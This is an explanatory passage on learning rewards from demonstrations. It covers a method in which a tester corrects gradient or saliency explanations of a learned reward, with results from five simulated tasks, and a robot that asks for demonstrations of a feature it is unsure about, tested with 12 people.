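Their example is a car that has learned to stop for people walking dogs. The data contain no dogs without people, so the reward might depend on people, on dogs, on either, or only on the two together. An explanation for a scene with a person and a dog can show that the dog has little influence by itself. The tester can object to this without thinking of stray dogs, and the correction also applies to them.

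For a linear reward, one correct gradient from the tester identifies the reward, because the gradient is the full list of weights. Asking for it is almost the same as asking the tester to write down the reward. Asking for comparisons is more realistic. If the explanations pointed in random directions, each comparison would rule out half of the remaining rewards on average, and seven would rule out 99 per cent. Saliency maps show the size of each feature's influence but not its sign, so even a perfect map can leave up to 2ᵈ possible rewards for d features.

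Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five small simulated domains. The test environments contained situations missing from the training data. The table gives the average reward with comparisons as feedback, where higher is better.

| Task | IRL alone | With gradients | With saliency maps | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stop for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
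| Avoid lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Plan a safe route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collect coins, avoid enemies | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

The lava task shows that an explanation can reveal something absent from the training data, which contained no lava. A linear reward has the same gradient in every state, so explaining a state without lava still reveals the weight on lava. Additional ranked trajectories from the same source stopped helping after 128 for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks. In the dog task, saliency maps gave much worse results than no explanations, because they showed that dogs affected the reward but not whether they raised or lowered it.

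These results show what accurate feedback can do. Mahmud and colleagues report no experiments with people, and their proofs assume that the tester never ranks a pair wrongly. A tired tester might do worse on the 64 comparisons they used for linear rewards.

Anyone can check a reward from any family in this way, but the correction step needs several candidate rewards, which Bayesian IRL supplies and cloning doesn't. The explanations change under potential shaping, which is an advantage here. A driver who likes the sea would reject a reward that credits the left turn, even though it fits all 100 drives, and that answer adds the information missing from the demonstrations.

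### A robot that names what it is unsure of

REVEALE relies on the tester to notice a fault. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a more recent method, in which the robot names the part of the reward it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations. In the paper's example, a person teaching a robot to carry coffee past a laptop keeps the cup upright every time but passes the laptop at varying distances. The distance may not matter, or the person may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

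Their model gives each feature i a reward weight θᵢ and an attention level βᵢ. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ), where φᵢ is the total for that feature. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the behaviour, so a product near zero could mean that the person doesn't care about the feature or wasn't attending to it. The robot deals with this in four steps:

1. Measure how much each feature varies between demonstrations, and compare this with simulated demonstrators who either pursued the feature or ignored it.
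2. Find the set of features that the person most probably neglected. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task.
3. Name the neglected feature in a sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and ask for more demonstrations.
4. Fit the reward by maximum-entropy IRL. The new demonstrations count heavily for the named feature, and the old ones count heavily for the others.

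In simulation, this recovered the reward better than asking about random features when the demonstrator had neglected any one of four features. A study with 12 people and a real robot arm then tested whether the sentence helps. Each person gave new demonstrations after no guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned, and after hearing the sentence. Performance rose by 0.021 with the sentence, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after watching the robot, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test trajectories.

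The difference between the sentence and the alternatives is statistically clear but small. Watching the robot was no better than having no guidance, which suggests that people struggle to infer a robot's misunderstanding from its behaviour. The result applies to the sentence combined with the extra weighting, and that weighting makes sense only if the robot knows what the person was attending to. The robot also named the correct feature every time because Merker and colleagues chose it in advance. A robot that had to find the feature itself would sometimes ask about the wrong one.

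The question is based on the demonstrations, not the recovered reward, so it stays the same if an equivalent reward is used. The method needs named features, but its detection step could run before inverse reinforcement learning, behavioural cloning or apprenticeship learning begins. Behavioural cloning could add the new demonstrations to its training data, but it has no direct equivalent of the weighting by feature.

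The method is designed for neglected features, which are a different problem from potential shaping. In the road example, the left turn and the coast road always occur together, so they vary by the same amount. If a robot named both, it would learn from more careful drives whether the 20 right turns were slips, but not whether the driver likes the left turn itself or the coast road.
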